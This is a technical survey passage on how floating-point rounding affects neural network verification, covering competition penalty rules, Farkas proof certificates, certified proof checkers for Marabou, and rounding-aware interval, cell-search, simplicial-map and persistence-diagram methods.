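In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the constraints exactly, and recomputed its output with one fixed version of the reference software. If the output missed the required condition by at most 10^−4, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise another tool's proof. A false proof caused by a small rounding error can therefore escape a penalty.

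Not every penalty indicates a false proof. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because their output files differed slightly from the expected format. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), NNV has 41 penalties and no correct answers on one image benchmark, which looks more like one systematic fault than 41 rounding errors.

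### Proofs that a second program can check

A mature verifier is too complex to prove correct directly, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program can check. In Gokavarapu's version, the proof consists of fractions that multiply known inequalities.

To prove f ≥ 1/10 for the example network on the square with e = 2/5, the verifier must show that h1 + h2 ≤ 9/10. The first two rows below are the upper lines of the linear relaxation, with the terms rearranged.

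| Known inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 − (3/8)x1 − (3/8)x2 ≤ 3/10 | 1 |
| h2 − (3/8)x1 + (3/8)x2 ≤ 3/10 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 2/5 | 3/4 |

The checker works in exact fractions:

1. It confirms that no multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse an inequality.
2. It multiplies the left-hand sides and adds them. The terms in x1 and x2 cancel, leaving h1 + h2.
3. It does the same on the right and gets 3/10 + 3/10 + 3/10 = 9/10.

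If rounding had led the solver to output 0.7499 instead of 3/4, the x1 terms wouldn't cancel and the checker would reject the proof. A rounding error in the solver can therefore prevent certification, but it can't produce a false certificate.

The same method can discard a case in branch and bound. Adding the row −h1 − h2 ≤ −1, which means that f ≤ 0, with multiplier 1 gives 0 ≤ −1/10. This contradiction is called a Farkas certificate, and one exists for every inconsistent system of linear inequalities. Gokavarapu shows that a certificate needs at most one more non-zero multiplier than the system has variables. A complete proof must also justify the bounds behind the first two rows and show that the cases cover the whole input set. Gokavarapu provides the theory and worked examples, but no tool or benchmark results.

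The complete verifier Marabou produces proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that goes through Marabou's tree of cases and tests the evidence at each leaf. If Marabou has wrongly discarded a case because of rounding, the check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning. A solver with exact arithmetic can then try to find a correct proof for that leaf.

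Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. This checker has several modes, because more reliable checking usually scales less well. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues added formal guarantees for the checker, including a proof of the mathematical result behind Farkas certificates.

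Exact checking removes rounding errors from the verifier but not from the network. In the example, the proof gives f ≥ 1/10, so it also covers a floating-point version whose computed f always differs from the exact value by less than 1/10. Proving that the difference stays that small still requires a rounding bound like Murray's.

Verifiers can avoid this step by modelling every rounding operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats networks as ordinary programs and gives 912 problems to eight software verifiers. CBMC gave 375 correct answers and 69 wrong ones in the set-up where it solved the most problems. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its best set-up, but solved only 162 problems. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead, by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. Rounding the results to these multiples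 then removes any small numerical error, whatever the order of the additions.

### Intervals can be exact in floating point

The approximation theorem for interval bounds also assumes real numbers, and its constructions can fail in floating point. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that accounts for rounding. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, it constructs a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box. The theorem covers most activation functions in use, including ReLU and sigmoid.

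This result is stronger than the real-number theorem, which requires a continuous function and leaves an error. It is possible because a network in computer arithmetic has to handle only finitely many inputs and boxes. For instance, no ReLU network over the real numbers has exact triangle bounds for max(x1, x2) on every box, but a floating-point network can have exact interval bounds for it. The theorem holds even for networks whose only activation function is the identity. Such a network is linear over the real numbers, but rounding makes it nonlinear.

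The theorem implies that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions on the chosen inputs and that interval bounds can certify at the same radius. The interval computation rounds to nearest and adds terms in the same order as the network, so its bounds directly enclose the network's floating-point outputs, whereas outward rounding encloses the outputs of exact real arithmetic.

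Hwang and colleagues have released code for the construction, which is too large to be practical. It can require a separate subnetwork for every box on which the function is above a given value. With a single float32 input, boxes are intervals, and there are about 2 × 10^18 of them between −1 and 1. The theorem rules out a basic limit on what interval-certifiable networks can compute, but it doesn't provide a way to train them.

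### Cells in floating point

The published guarantees for GeoCert, simplicial-map networks, boundary checking and the Stable Rank Network do not account for rounding in the network. Accounting for it in GeoCert is simple in principle. If rounding changes the example's margin by at most 0.001, GeoCert can search for the nearest point where f falls to 0.001 instead of 0. The boundary in the upper cell then moves from x1 + x2 = 1.2 to x1 + x2 = 1.199, and the certified l∞ radius falls from 0.6 to 0.5995.

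Solver errors can be more serious, because GeoCert relies on the solver to find the walls between cells. In the example, if the solver missed the walls of the right cell, GeoCert would certify an l2 radius of 0.849 instead of 0.7. A Farkas certificate for every rejected wall would prevent this, because a checker using exact arithmetic could confirm that no input satisfies the wall's inequalities.

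Cell searches must also recognise exact zeros, because every unit that switches at a wall has z = 0 there. Hyperlyve can handle the Lyapunov networks that Reachable Polyhedral Marching failed on, but it discards very thin cells. The function can have a different slope in a thin cell, so a rigorous proof would need to show that discarding it is safe.

### Triangulations, ties and persistence diagrams

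To apply the circle test for a Delaunay triangulation, a program computes the sign of a determinant. For the four corners of a square, the determinant is exactly zero and either diagonal is acceptable. With rounded coordinates, the program may make inconsistent choices and produce triangles that overlap or leave gaps, in which case the scores are no longer continuous. The scores remain continuous if the triangulation is valid but not quite Delaunay. Computing the determinant with exact fractions gives the correct sign, and a program can save time by doing this only when the floating-point result is too close to zero to trust.

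A simplicial-map network must find the simplex that contains an input. Near a face shared by two simplices, rounding can make a barycentric coordinate slightly negative in both, so that neither appears to contain the input. SIMAP avoids this failure because it finds the simplex by sorting the coordinates, which always gives a result. If rounding swaps two nearly equal coordinates, SIMAP picks a neighbouring simplex with almost the same scores.

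Ties are more fragile because rounding can break them. Suppose an input has weights 0.1 and 0.2 on two corners labelled A, 0.3 on one labelled B, and 0.2 on each of two corners with other labels. A and B tie at 0.3 in exact arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the network returns A. The program preserves the band of ties from Theorem 3 only if it computes the tied scores in exactly the same way.

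A classifier is safer if it refuses to answer when the lead is small. If each computed score is within δ of its real value, the classifier can require a computed lead above τ + 2δ before answering. The real lead is then above τ, so inputs with different labels are still more than 2τ/G apart.

Persistence diagrams tolerate rounding better, because the stability theorem applies to numerical errors as well as to attacks. If rounding changes the radius at which each simplex appears by at most η, and no simplex appears before its faces, the diagram moves by at most η. Subtracting 2η from the certified radius accounts for this error in both the original and the perturbed point cloud. The l∞-distance neurons add little further error, since only the subtraction and the added constant require rounding, while absolute values and maxima are computed exactly.
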